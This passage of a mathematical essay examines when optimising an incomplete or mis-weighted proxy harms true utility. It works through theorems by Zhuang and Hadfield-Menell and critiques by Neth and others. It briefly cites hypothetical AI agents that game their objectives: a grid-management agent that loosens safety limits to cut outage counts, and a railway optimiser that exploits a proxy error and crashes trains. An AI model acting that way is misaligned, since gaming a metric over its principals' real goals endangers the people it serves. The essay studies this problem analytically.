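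This difference depends partly on the units. Suppose the town recorded each use of water by its logarithm, writing $X = \ln x$ and $Y = \ln y$. True utility would then be $X + Y$, which is linear, and the limit on water would become $e^X + e^Y \le 2$ (where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms). The reservoir would look like a case where each further unit of $X$ or $Y$ takes more water than the last. The loss would still be unlimited, but the reason would be that $Y$ has no lower bound.

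The same conversion works in the other direction for Neth's department. If $2^x$ and $2^y$ are amounts of working time, the department has 20 units of time to share between quantity and significance, and its utility is the sum of their logarithms to base 2. The best split is 10 units each, which gives a utility of 6.64, as before. A floor of 0 on significance means that at least 1 unit of time goes to it. If the other 19 go to quantity, utility is 4.25, also as before.

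One NeurIPS reviewer wanted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to make utility linear throughout and put all the curvature into the constraint, mainly to make the paper easier to read, and raised its score once they planned to do so. The published content example follows that advice, but the main theorems still allow utility to curve. The reviewer also wondered whether many of the results were "just nonlinear warps" of the linear case, but guessed that this wasn't quite true.

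The guess looks too cautious when true utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Measuring each attribute by the utility it contributes then makes true utility linear. This conversion doesn't affect the comparison of sensitivities, because changing an attribute's unit scales its effect on utility and its use of the resource by the same factor. The conversion can fail when the attributes interact, for instance if irrigation is worthless unless the farmers have enough drinking water to survive.

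An optimiser's reach depends on the unit used to measure it. An optimiser that can take tap water from 1 unit to 0.1 has a reach of 0.9 in units of water and about 2.3 in natural logarithms. If it can go on to 0.01, its reach grows by a tenth in units of water but doubles in logarithms. Anyone claiming that losses grow faster than reach therefore has to specify the unit first.

### Where the trade is harmless or helpful

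With linear utility and linear costs, each attribute's sensitivity is constant, so there is no turning point. If the two sensitivities are equal, as in the top row of the first table, the town doesn't care how the manager divides the water. If they differ, each litre moved helps or harms the town as much as the first did.

Neth's linear case, with true utility $x + 2y$ and the limit $x + y \le 5$, is harmless only because the proxy is $y$. If the proxy were $x$, an optimiser starting from (0, 5) would lower true utility in equal steps from 10 to 5. Linearity rules out the initial rise that makes a bad proxy look good, but not the loss. Cross and colleagues give a linear example in which people value $2a + b$ and the proxy is $a + 2b$, and note that the outcome depends on the shape of the feasible set. Under the limit $a + b \le 1$ with no negative values, maximising the proxy gives people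 a utility of 1 instead of 2. If $a$ and $b$ could each reach 1 independently, the same state would maximise both functions.

When utility is *convex*, meaning that each further unit adds more than the one before, concentrating resources raises it. Setting $e = -1$ in the formula for $g$ gives a change of exactly $+r^2$ from the balanced start. Time spent learning an instrument may have convex utility for someone who hopes to become a soloist. A student who practises violin and piano for an hour a day each could well do better by dropping one, and parents who count only the violin hours would push the student in the right direction.

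With convex utility and an unbalanced start, the usual curve is inverted, so utility falls before it rises. If the student begins with half an hour of violin and an hour and a half of piano, shifting time to the violin first lowers utility by 0.25. Utility returns to its starting level once an hour has been shifted, and ends 0.75 above it. Parents who gave up when utility first fell might stop at its lowest point.

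Utility is probably convex in many real attributes at low levels and concave at high ones. A quarter of a bridge is useless, and a second bridge beside the first adds less value than the first did. Optimising a proxy that counts spending on bridges might therefore do good for a while, even though it takes money from everything else.

### The reverse Goodhart argument

Stuart Armstrong's forum post *The reverse Goodhart problem* points out that optimising a proxy can also produce gains, and questions what people mean when they expect a proxy to fail. It distinguishes two claims. The first, that maximising a proxy achieves less than maximising the goal itself, is close to a tautology. The second, that the goal rises more slowly and eventually falls when an optimiser pushes hard on the proxy, is false for many pairs of proxy and goal.

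The post constructs a counterexample from any true utility $U$ that falls when an optimiser pushes its proxy $P$ too far, by defining a mirror-image goal $U' = 2P - U$. Under ordinary conditions $P$ and $U$ are about equal, so $U'$ is too, and $P$ looks like an equally good proxy for both. If hard optimisation raises $P$ from 10 to 20, while $U$ rises for a time and then drops to 8, $U'$ ends at 32. Armstrong concludes that anyone who expects $U$ to fall must know something particular about $U$, since optimising the same proxy raises $U'$.

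Commenters on the post called this cheating, because the mirror-image goal has the proxy built into it. If $U$ is human flourishing and $P$ is GDP, then $U'$ is twice GDP minus human flourishing, so GDP naturally tracks it. Armstrong replied that the two goals are symmetric, since $U$ is equally $2P - U'$, and that they are almost equally hard to define. So the complexity of human values can't by itself explain why people expect one kind of divergence and not the other.

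Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model offers an explanation for a proxy that omits an attribute. $P$ does not depend on the unmeasured attribute $y$, so if $U$ rises with $y$, the mirror-image goal $2P - U$ must fall with it. A town with that goal would want its taps to run dry, and a manager who empties them would serve it well. The model excludes the mirror-image goal by assuming that true utility rises with every attribute, which amounts to assuming people know they want the things the proxy leaves out.

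That assumption doesn't exclude every reverse case. One commenter suggested a true utility of $x^2 + y$ with $x$ as the proxy, where the principal wants both attributes but cares relatively less about neglecting $y$ as $x$ grows. The commenter's example was a game with a beginner's strategy and an expert's strategy, in which skill at the expert's strategy becomes an increasingly good guide to skill at the game. If the two attributes share a total of 2 and start at 1 each, moving $r$ units from $y$ to $x$ raises true utility by $r + r^2$. If $x$ starts at 0.1 and $y$ at 1.9, true utility falls until $x$ reaches 0.5, which fits the commenter's description of the reverse problem as being below a proxy's range of validity.

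Armstrong's more natural examples use a proxy that is more concave than the target. In one kind, the proxy is a concave function of true utility, such as its logarithm. If the two are scaled to match under ordinary conditions, true utility grows faster than the proxy as both increase. But as the same commenter noted, maximising $U$ and maximising $\ln U$ lead to the same actions, leaving aside decisions under uncertainty. Nothing is traded away in this case, so it has little bearing on what happens to an omitted attribute.

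In the other kind, the principal wants the highest average welfare and the proxy is the welfare of the worst-off person. The proxy and the target can rank states differently. But the average is never lower than the worst-off person's welfare, so if the proxy rises above the old average, the average must have risen too.

Until then there is no such guarantee. Suppose two people have welfare of 4 and 10, an average of 7, and the only way to help the first is a wasteful transfer that leaves both at 5. The proxy rises from 4 to 5, but the average falls from 7 to 5. A concave proxy protects the target when there are enough resources to raise the worst-off person's welfare a lot. With a fixed supply and a wasteful transfer, it can produce the same sort of loss as in the reservoir manager example.

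## How the loss depends on how far the unmeasured attribute can fall

A reservoir manager who can take nine tenths of the tap water can do far more harm than one who can take half. As the remaining tap water approaches zero, the harm levels off under some utility functions and grows without limit under others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a general condition for unlimited harm. When it holds, the optimiser will push the principal's true utility below any given level, however low, if an unmeasured attribute can fall far enough. Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another, and proposes two replacements.

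### Theorem 2

For each level of utility $u$, let

$$K_u = \{s : U(s) \ge u, \; C(s) \le 0\}.$$

The set $K_u$ contains every state that the resource limit allows and that the principal values at $u$ or more. The floors don't apply, so an attribute can be at −1,000 in $K_u$ even if its floor is 0.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation *u-costly* if true utility must end up at $u$ or lower as the proxy approaches its highest feasible value, whatever path the optimiser takes. By Theorem 2, the following two conditions are equivalent:

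- $K_u$ is compact for every $u$.
- For every $u$, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute $k$, there is a number $B$ such that optimisation is $u$-costly whenever $b_k < B$.

A set of states is *compact* if it is closed (it includes its edges) and bounded (it does not stretch to infinity in any direction). $K_u$ is always closed because $U$ and $C$ are continuous, so it is compact whenever it is bounded. In Neth's department, where true utility is $x + y$ and the limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, every state in $K_4$ has both $x$ and $y$ between about −0.26 and 4.26, because any state outside that range either breaks the limit or has true utility below 4.

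Compactness fails in Neth's linear case, where true utility is $x + 2y$ and the constraint is $x + y \le 5$. Each unit of $x$ given up makes room for a unit of $y$, which is worth twice as much, so $x$ can fall indefinitely without making the state worse. If the proxy is $y$, lowering the floor of $x$ from 0 to −10 raises the final true utility from 10 to 20.

To see why compactness is sufficient, let $B$ be the lowest value that an unmeasured attribute $k$ takes in $K_u$, for some level $u$, and suppose the floor of $k$ is below $B$. Among the states in $K_u$ that satisfy the other floors, one has the highest proxy score, because a continuous function reaches a maximum on a compact set. In that state $k$ is above its floor, so the optimiser can make the exchange from Theorem 1, lowering $k$ slightly and using what this frees to raise a measured attribute. The new state has a higher proxy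 score than any feasible state with true utility of at least $u$. An optimiser that approaches the highest feasible score must eventually pass the best score in $K_u$, and from then on true utility is below $u$.

For the converse, suppose some $K_u$ is not compact. It contains an infinite sequence of states in which some attribute rises or falls without limit while utility stays at $u$ or more. If the attribute rises, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make it the whole proxy. If it falls, they leave it out and use all the others to build a proxy that increases along the sequence. Either way, the optimiser can push the proxy as high as it will go and keep returning to states with utility at least $u$. This construction may need several attributes to fall at once, so $B$ should not depend on the other floors. Taking the lowest value of $k$ over all of $K_u$ ensures this.

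$B$ does depend on $u$, however. True utility rises with every attribute, so no feasible state is worse than the one with every attribute at its floor, and the loss can't exceed $U(s^{(0)}) - U(b)$. The claim in the paper's introduction that optimising an incomplete proxy "eventually leads the principal to be arbitrarily worse off" therefore can't hold for any one set of floors. In the department, a floor of −0.26 on $y$ is the break-even point for a utility of 4. Guaranteeing a utility below −10 would take a floor of about −14.3.

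A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper paraphrased Theorem 2 as something close to a tautology: moving arbitrarily far can lower utility without limit, unless one can move arbitrarily far without that happening. The paraphrase is fair to the compactness condition, but it leaves out that one low floor is enough to cause the loss, and that the optimiser will reach that floor under every incomplete proxy.

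The theorem also needs the cost function to rise with every attribute at every level. The content-recommendation example doesn't meet this condition, because its cost rises with an attribute only when that attribute is above zero. True utility therefore still ends at 14.1, however low the floors are. Every $K_u$ in the example is compact, though, because the limit on the sum of squares confines all states to a ball, and a figure caption in the paper attributes the eventual loss of utility to Theorem 2.

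### Why diminishing returns make the set compact

Checking compactness directly would mean examining infinitely many sets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together guarantee it:

1. The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute rises, and tends to zero.
2. $U$ and $C$ are both *additively separable*, meaning that each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece.
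3. $\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i} \ge \eta$ for some $\eta > 0$ and every attribute $i$, so each further unit of an attribute always uses at least a certain amount of the resource.

These conditions are easier to understand if we measure each attribute by the amount of resource it uses. The resource limit then becomes a cap on the sum of the attributes, and an attribute's sensitivity becomes the slope of its utility. Condition 1 means that utility is concave in each attribute and that its slope eventually flattens out. Condition 3 means that lowering an attribute far enough can free any amount of the resource.

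Suppose the state moves in a straight line forever without breaking the limit. Some attributes must fall to free resources for any that rise. The rising ones add less and less utility per unit of resource, while each unit taken from a falling one lowers utility by at least as much as it did at the start. Utility must therefore eventually drop below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell check only straight lines. This is enough because $K_u$ is convex when attributes are measured in units of resource, and an unbounded closed convex region always contains a straight line that goes on forever. Without convexity, an unbounded region could curve away from every straight line.

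The reviewer called additive separability "an incredibly strong assumption", and the proposition fails without it. Suppose two pipes water the same field, with flows $x$ and $y$, and true utility is $1 - e^{-(x+y)}$ under the limit $x + y \le 2$. The sensitivity of each pipe's flow falls towards zero as that flow rises, and each unit of flow always uses one unit of water, so conditions 1 and 3 hold. But the field benefits equally from water from either pipe, so an optimiser that measures only one pipe can send all the water through it without lowering true utility.

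The conditions are not necessary either. Neth's department does not satisfy condition 3, but every $K_u$ is compact. The condition fails because $2^y$ is already small when $y$ is low, so cutting significance from 0 towards minus infinity frees at most one unit of working time.

### When the floor is not low enough

Neth objects that Theorem 2 shows only that optimising a proxy would do harm if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. With a floor of 0 on significance $y$, a department that maximises its paper count $x$ ends worse off if it starts at (3, 3) but slightly better off if it starts at (2, 2), because significance then reaches its floor before the damage outweighs the benefit. $K_u$ is compact for every $u$ in both cases.

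Lowering the floor shows how far away the harm is. With a floor of $b$ on significance, the optimiser ends with $y = b$ and $x = \log_2(20 - 2^b)$, so true utility is

$$b + \log_2(20 - 2^b).$$

This allows a comparison, at different floors, of Neth's actual loss, measured from the start, and ideal loss, measured from the best feasible state. (If the proxy is equally high in several states, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest true utility.) Starting from (2, 2), they are:

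| Floor of $y$ | Reach | Final $x$ | Final true utility | Actual loss | Ideal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −0.25 | 2.40 |
| −0.26 | 2.26 | 4.26 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.64 |
| −1 | 3 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 0.71 | 3.36 |
| −2 | 4 | 4.30 | 2.30 | 1.70 | 4.34 |
| −5 | 7 | 4.32 | −0.68 | 4.68 | 7.32 |
| −10 | 12 | 4.32 | −5.68 | 9.68 | 12.32 |

The gain becomes a loss when the floor is about −0.26, only slightly below the floor in Neth's example. Below that, lowering the floor by another unit reduces utility by almost a full unit. Lowering the floor from 0 to −10 reduces significance by ten units and adds only 0.07 units of papers.

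If the department starts from (3, 3) and the floor is 2, it ends at (4, 2) and breaks even, since its utility is still 6. Any reach above 1 therefore causes a net loss from (3, 3), whereas from (2, 2) the reach must exceed 2.26. From the best state, where both attributes are about 3.32, any reach does harm. A principal who starts out worse off can let the optimiser go further before it does net damage.

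Whether real floors are low enough depends on the attribute. A paper with a significance of 0 adds nothing to what its readers know. A paper with invented data might have a significance below 0, because it misleads its readers, and inventing data takes less time than running the experiment. A department that could publish such papers undetected would have a floor well below −0.26. If referees reliably caught them, its reach would stop at about 2.

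Neth's objection applies more to the paper's broader claims than to the theorem, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a sufficiently low floor as one of two "key criteria". The objection also concerns only the endpoint. A department that starts at (2, 2) and uses its spare time first still overoptimises before reaching it.

The two losses differ by the improvement that a perfect optimiser could make from the starting state. This difference doesn't depend on the proxy or, in the department example, on the floor, so both losses grow by the same amount as the floor falls. Neth's rule compares the ideal loss with the utility given up to find and maximise true utility, which is right if the only alternative is to maximise the proxy. But with a floor of −5 and 5 units of utility given up, maximising true utility leaves the department with 1.64 and maximising the proxy leaves it with −0.68, while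 doing nothing leaves it with 4. If the department can also do nothing, finding and maximising true utility is worthwhile only if the utility given up is less than both the ideal loss and the possible improvement of 2.64.

### When there is a limit to how bad things can get

Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If utility can never fall below some level $u$, then $K_u$ contains every state that the resource limit allows. That set is unbounded, because lowering an attribute never breaks the limit. Neth finds this exclusion implausible, since optimising a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a worst possible outcome.

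Neth notes that unbounded utility also causes trouble for decisions under uncertainty, which is an independent reason to want a lower bound. For example, a gamble that loses $2^n$ units of utility with probability $1/2^n$, for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, has an infinite expected loss. Someone who maximised expected utility would accept any finite loss of utility to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of having to take it.

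Neth's example of a bounded utility function applies the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, to the department's utility, which becomes $\sigma(x + y)$. The best state and the corner where the optimiser ends up are the same as before, but the loss starting from (3, 3) is about 0.012 instead of 1.75.

A small change to Theorem 2 would accommodate this example. The proof that compactness is sufficient works for one level $u$ at a time. With utility $\sigma(x + y)$, the set $K_u$ is compact for every $u$ above 0, so for any such level, a low enough floor guarantees a final utility below it. Utility can't fall without limit, but it can get arbitrarily close to its lower bound of 0. The original condition fails only because it also requires compactness for levels at or below 0, which every state reaches.

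Bounding utility makes more difference when the bound applies to each attribute separately. Suppose a city has two lakes and can reduce the waste in one only by diverting it to the other. Let $x$ and $y$ be how clean the lakes are, with $x + y \le 4$, and let true utility be $\sigma(x) + \sigma(y)$. A pristine lake is then worth almost 1 and a dead one almost 0. Both lakes start at 2, and the city measures only the first.

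| Reach | First lake | Second lake | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 8 | −4 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 10 | −6 | 1.00 |

The first unit of reach adds 0.08 to the loss, the second 0.20, the third 0.22 and the fourth 0.15. The loss accelerates at first because the second lake is on the concave part of its curve, where each further load of waste does more harm than the last. It grows more slowly once the lake is on the convex part, because hardly any fish are left to lose. Someone who tested only reaches between 0 and 3 would see the loss keep accelerating and could easily conclude that it had no limit.

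Here $K_u$ is compact for every $u$ above 1 but not for $u = 1$. For any level above 1, a low enough floor therefore guarantees a final utility below that level, but no floor guarantees a final utility below 1. The city loses one lake and keeps the other, and how bad that is depends on the state the lakes started in. If both had been nearly dead, at −3 and −1, with a total value of about 0.32, cleaning up the measured lake would bring the total above 1 however dirty the other became, so the optimiser could not cause a net loss, whatever its reach.

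An increasing concave function on the whole real line has no lower bound, because its slope is positive at every point and can only get steeper further down. So if an attribute can fall forever while its utility stays above some limit, its returns cannot diminish everywhere. In the lakes example, utility turns convex at low levels. An attribute with a natural floor can have both diminishing returns everywhere and a limit on the loss. With isoelastic utility and $e = 0.5$, for example, tap water has diminishing returns all the way down to zero and a finite worst case.

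Cross and colleagues (2026) also find serious failures with bounded utility, and all their results concern bounded value functions. They call a proxy "catastrophic" without qualification only if it brings expected true utility down to the lowest value that true utility takes in any state. The two lakes are only a partial catastrophe by that standard, because the optimiser gains nothing by ruining the lake it measures.

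Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, confine true reward to the range from −1 to 1. Their baseline is the best that a policy can do without information about its environment or the designer's preferences, which they treat as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold no higher than this baseline. In one of their examples, a software agent manages an electricity grid and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The grid was safer under its human operators, so the expected result is an actual loss as well as an ideal one.

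Marklund and colleagues' main theorem gives a minimum for the information about true reward that a proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to stay above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an agent with a meaningless objective would score about 0.01 (allowing for the spread of its results), and even a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about any particular outcome. The proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits of this information. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad can infer nothing about the next. An extension relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same reward. Neither version includes attributes or floors, so the results are evidence that bounded utility doesn't prevent serious failures, but not evidence about how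 the loss depends on reach.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth sets out the case against proxies in two premises: maximising a proxy brings every unmeasured attribute to its floor, and it is bad for every unmeasured attribute to be there. Maximising a proxy is therefore bad. Theorem 1 supplies the first premise, and Neth proposes two conditions that would support the second without any assumption about compactness.

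*Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmeasured attribute is above its floor. The state where the proxy is highest has every unmeasured attribute at its floor, so it can't be one of the best states, and the ideal loss is positive. The condition depends only on which states are best, not on how much better they are or how the others rank, so someone can accept it while doubting that value can be measured on a precise scale.

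Neth defends Minimal Balance by imagining the attributes as parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, with the proxy representing only some of them. A reasonable settlement wouldn't leave all the others with nothing. John Nash's solution, the standard one in bargaining theory, avoids this because it maximises the product of the parties' gains, which is zero if anyone gains nothing. But true utility need not be a product. A principal whose utility is $x + 2y$, under the limit $x + y \le 5$, would give everything to $y$. The analogy is therefore convincing only if one already thinks that the unmeasured attributes should get a share.

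Minimal Balance can also depend on the floor. In a footnote, Neth gives a case where compactness holds but Minimal Balance fails. True utility is $x + 2y$, the limit is $2^{x+3} + 2^y \le 20$, both floors are 0, and $x$ is unmeasured. The best state has $x = 0$ and $y \approx 3.58$, and an optimiser that maximises $y$ would also choose this state. If the floor of $x$ drops to −1, the best state has $x$ slightly below zero and a utility of 7.21, but the optimiser chooses (−1, 4), where utility is 7. Minimal Balance now holds and the ideal loss is 0.21, although the principal's values and the resource limit are unchanged.

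*Actual Balance* compares the outcome with the starting state instead of the best one. It requires some unmeasured attribute $k$ to start above its floor, and every feasible state with $k$ at its floor to be worse than the start. By Theorem 1 the optimiser brings $k$ to its floor, so the actual loss is positive. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because the best state is at least as good as the start and so can't have $k$ at its floor. The condition uses only an ordering of states from better to worse, not a numerical scale.

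The department shows why Actual Balance is really a condition on reach. From (2, 2) with a floor of 0, the state (4.25, 0) has significance at its floor and is better than the start, so Actual Balance fails. With a floor of −0.3, the best state with significance at its floor is worth 3.96, and Actual Balance holds. In general, let $m_k$ be the lowest value that $k$ takes in any state that the resource limit and the other floors allow and that is at least as good as the start. Actual Balance holds for $k$ exactly when

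$$s_k^{(0)} - b_k > s_k^{(0)} - m_k.$$

If the optimiser can go all the way to the floor, the left side is its reach. The right side is the break-even reach, which is 2.26 from (2, 2) and 1 from (3, 3). If $k$ could fall forever without making things worse than they were at the start, $m_k$ doesn't exist and there is no break-even reach.

Neth criticises Theorem 2 for relying on low floors, but Actual Balance relies on them too. If $K_u$ is compact at the starting level of utility, a break-even reach exists, and Actual Balance adds that the distance to the floor exceeds this reach. Actual Balance is an improvement because it concerns only one level of utility and allows utility to be bounded. It holds for the two lakes from (2, 2) even with a floor of 0, where $K_u$ is not compact.

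| Case | Compactness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department from (3, 3), floor 0 | holds | holds | holds |
| Department from (2, 2), floor 0 | holds | holds | fails |
| Department from (2, 2), floor −0.3 | holds | holds | holds |
| Neth's footnote case, floor 0 | holds | fails | fails |
| Two lakes from (2, 2), floor 0 | fails | holds | holds |
| Utility $x + 2y$, limit $x + y \le 5$, proxy $y$, floor 0 | fails | fails | fails |

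Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is used to support. Once the principal grants that every state with $k$ at its floor is worse than the present, the only remaining question is whether the optimiser will reach such a state. The argument is still useful because people can often judge an extreme case better than a marginal one. A head of department may not know whether a tenth more papers would make up for slightly less significance, but can be sure that no number of worthless papers would make up for having no significant ones.

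More broadly, Neth expects Actual Balance to hold because the world is already "somewhat well-rounded". This resembles Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why someone put it up. Existing arrangements often protect things that nobody measures. But the present balance is a poor guide when a principal picked the proxy because what it measures is scarce, as in the town with the dry fields.

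A floor also overstates the danger when something stops the optimiser above it. From (3, 3) with a floor of 0, Actual Balance holds, which suggests the department should expect a loss. But if the dean vetoes any paper with significance below 2.5, the department ends with $y = 2.5$ and $x \approx 3.84$, and its utility rises from 6 to 6.34. To predict the result, one has to replace the floor in Actual Balance with the lowest level the optimiser can reach.

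There can also be an actual loss when Actual Balance fails, because the condition has to hold for a single attribute. Suppose a town divides three units of water between its fields and two wells that supply the same houses, and measures only the water that goes to the fields. True utility is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y + z}$, where $x$ goes to the fields and $y$ and $z$ to the wells, and each starts with one unit. Emptying one well does no harm if its water goes to the other, so Actual Balance fails for both wells. But an optimiser that maximises $x$ empties both, and utility falls from 2.41 to 1.73. This case would be covered by the weaker condition that every feasible state with all the unmeasured attributes at their floors is worse than the start. The weaker condition is enough for Neth's argument, since all the unmeasured attributes reach their floors at once under Theorem 1.

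## Proxies that weigh attributes wrongly or measure them with error

The losses described so far come from attributes that the proxy leaves out. Including every attribute that matters in the proxy would prevent these losses if it also gave each attribute the right weight and measured it without error, but few real proxies do both.

### The worst point on the frontier

Cross and colleagues ask how much damage can come from a tradeoff proxy, which rises with every attribute people care about. They define an optimiser broadly, requiring only that the expected proxy score never falls as the optimiser's power $k$ grows, and that it approaches the maximum in the limit. An optimiser can approach the maximum gradually or jump to a single top-scoring state as soon as $k$ exceeds zero. A proxy is $\eta$-catastrophic only if it does its damage under every such optimiser and from every starting distribution.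 If two states tie for the top score and one of them is good, the proxy doesn't qualify, because some optimiser will settle on the good one.

A tradeoff proxy must peak on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, because anywhere else the optimiser could raise one attribute without lowering any other. Cross and colleagues prove that if the feasible set is bounded, every point on the frontier is the unique maximum of some tradeoff proxy. An $\eta$-catastrophic tradeoff proxy therefore exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true utility of $\eta$ or less.

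Their example is an AI agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its proxy rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and the agent has accurate data on both. Better ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals, so the frontier runs from a few excellent meals to many that nobody enjoys. A tradeoff proxy can peak at the many-meals end, where the agent gives up satisfaction completely even though more satisfaction would still raise its score.

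The department from earlier sections shows how wrong the weights have to be. Its true utility is $x + y$, where $x$ is the quantity of papers and $y$ their significance, and its limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Suppose its proxy is $wx + y$ and the floor of $y$ is 0:

| Weight on quantity ($w$) | Quantity | Significance | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 |
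| 9 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

With a weight of 19, the department reaches the same outcome as if it didn't measure significance at all. The two outcomes can coincide because, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the optimiser uses up the whole resource, so a subset proxy also peaks on the frontier. Adding the missing attributes to the proxy therefore doesn't rule out the old outcome unless the weights are reasonably accurate.

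For a tradeoff proxy, reach means how far along the frontier the optimiser can move. If a dean vetoes papers with a significance below 2, the department can go no further than (4, 2), and true utility stays at 6 or more however much the proxy overweights quantity. A lower floor lets the department move further. With a floor of −5 and a weight of 99, it would take significance down to −2.32 and true utility to 1.99. With a weight of 9, it would still stop at a significance of 1, whereas an optimiser with a subset proxy would go to −5. Extra reach therefore does no further harm once the optimiser has reached the tradeoff proxy's peak.

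Measuring every attribute also makes the very worst outcomes less likely. Optimising a tradeoff proxy can bring true utility to its lowest feasible value only if some feasible state, compared with each of the others, is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one other. Cross and colleagues call this possible but "not terribly natural". The restaurant doesn't meet the condition, since serving many joyless meals is still better than serving none.

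### Wrong weights and diminishing returns

Suppose the town with the reservoir now measures the water going to the taps as well as to the fields. It has two units of water to divide, and its true utility is $\ln x + \ln y$, where $x$ goes to the fields and $y$ to the taps. If the manager maximises $w \ln x + \ln y$ instead, the fields get $w$ times as much water as the taps.

| Weight on the fields ($w$) | Water to the taps | Loss of true utility |
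|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.952 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 1.107 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 3.239 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 5.523 |

The same calculation works for any number of uses. Let true utility be $\sum_j c_j \ln f_j$, where $f_j$ is the share of the budget that goes to use $j$, and let the weights $c_j$ add up to $C$. The best budget gives each use a share $p_j = c_j / C$. An optimiser with the wrong weights chooses other shares $q_j$, and the loss is

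$$C \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another. Small errors in the weights cause little loss, because the loss grows roughly with the square of the errors. But the loss grows without limit as the proxy's weight on a use approaches zero, and a weight of zero means the attribute is missing from the proxy.

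Too much weight on one use can be worse than too little. With ten equally valuable uses, each with $c_j = 1$, giving one a hundredth of its proper weight lowers utility by about 3.6 units, while giving it a hundred times its proper weight lowers utility by about 19.3 units, because the other nine uses then get too little.

Moderate errors do little damage here because the proxy has the same diminishing returns as true utility. Suppose the town instead tells the manager to maximise $1.01x + y$, which has no diminishing returns. Each litre sent to the fields then scores 1% more than a litre sent to the taps, however dry the taps are, so this 1% error in the weights leads the manager to send all the water to the fields, as if the proxy did not measure the taps at all.

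An intermediate case is a proxy that uses isoelastic utility, in which a larger $e$ makes returns diminish faster. The manager then divides the water between fields and taps in the ratio $w^{1/e}$ to 1. If $w = 2$, the fields get 1.4 times as much as the taps at $e = 2$, with a loss of 0.03, but 1,024 times as much at $e = 0.1$, with a loss of 5.5. A town unsure of its weights would therefore do well to use a proxy with strongly diminishing returns.

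### A spike at the worst state

Trainers might instead test the proxy's accuracy by comparing its scores with people's judgements of sample states. Cross and colleagues show that this gives little protection, using the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting valued at 0 causes a crash. A proxy that matched the first three values but gave the crash a score of 1 would be right about 75% of the settings, yet any sufficiently powerful optimiser using it would crash the trains. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one wrong score could still lead to a crash.

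This works because people in the example regard no setting as perfect. If some states had a true value of 1, the highest possible score, the proxy would also have to be wrong about all of them, or the optimiser might choose one.

In the continuous version, a state is a point in $[0,1]^n$ and all values lie between 0 and 1. A proxy passes the test if the probability that it differs from true utility by more than $\alpha$ on a sampled state is less than $\beta$. However small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, some catastrophic proxy passes. Cross and colleagues construct one by slightly trimming the extreme values of true utility, then adding a spike that rises to 1 at the worst state and a dip to 0 elsewhere, so that the proxy covers the full range. If the spike is narrow enough, random samples will almost never land on it, but the optimiser will eventually find it because it is the only place with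 a score of 1.

Cross and colleagues stress that the theorem shows only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and they call their construction unnatural. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. They consider assuming that simpler proxies are more probable, but note that the answer could then be almost anything, depending on how one measures simplicity.

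A stricter test, that the proxy is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ in any state, would avoid the problem, because the proxy's best state would then have a true utility within $2\varepsilon$ of the maximum. But nobody can check every state of the world. Limiting the optimiser's reach is easier. The theorem assumes that, before optimisation begins, every state has some chance of occurring, and a spike at a state the optimiser can't produce does no harm.

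### Noise in the measurement

A proxy can also weigh the right attributes correctly but measure them with random error. Suppose half of the papers submitted to a journal have a value of 1 and half have a value of 0. A referee's score is the paper's value plus an error that doesn't depend on that value. The table gives the chance that a paper with a given score has a value of 1, for three kinds of error.

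| Score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

(The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error is two-sided with a scale of 1, and the power-law error follows Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

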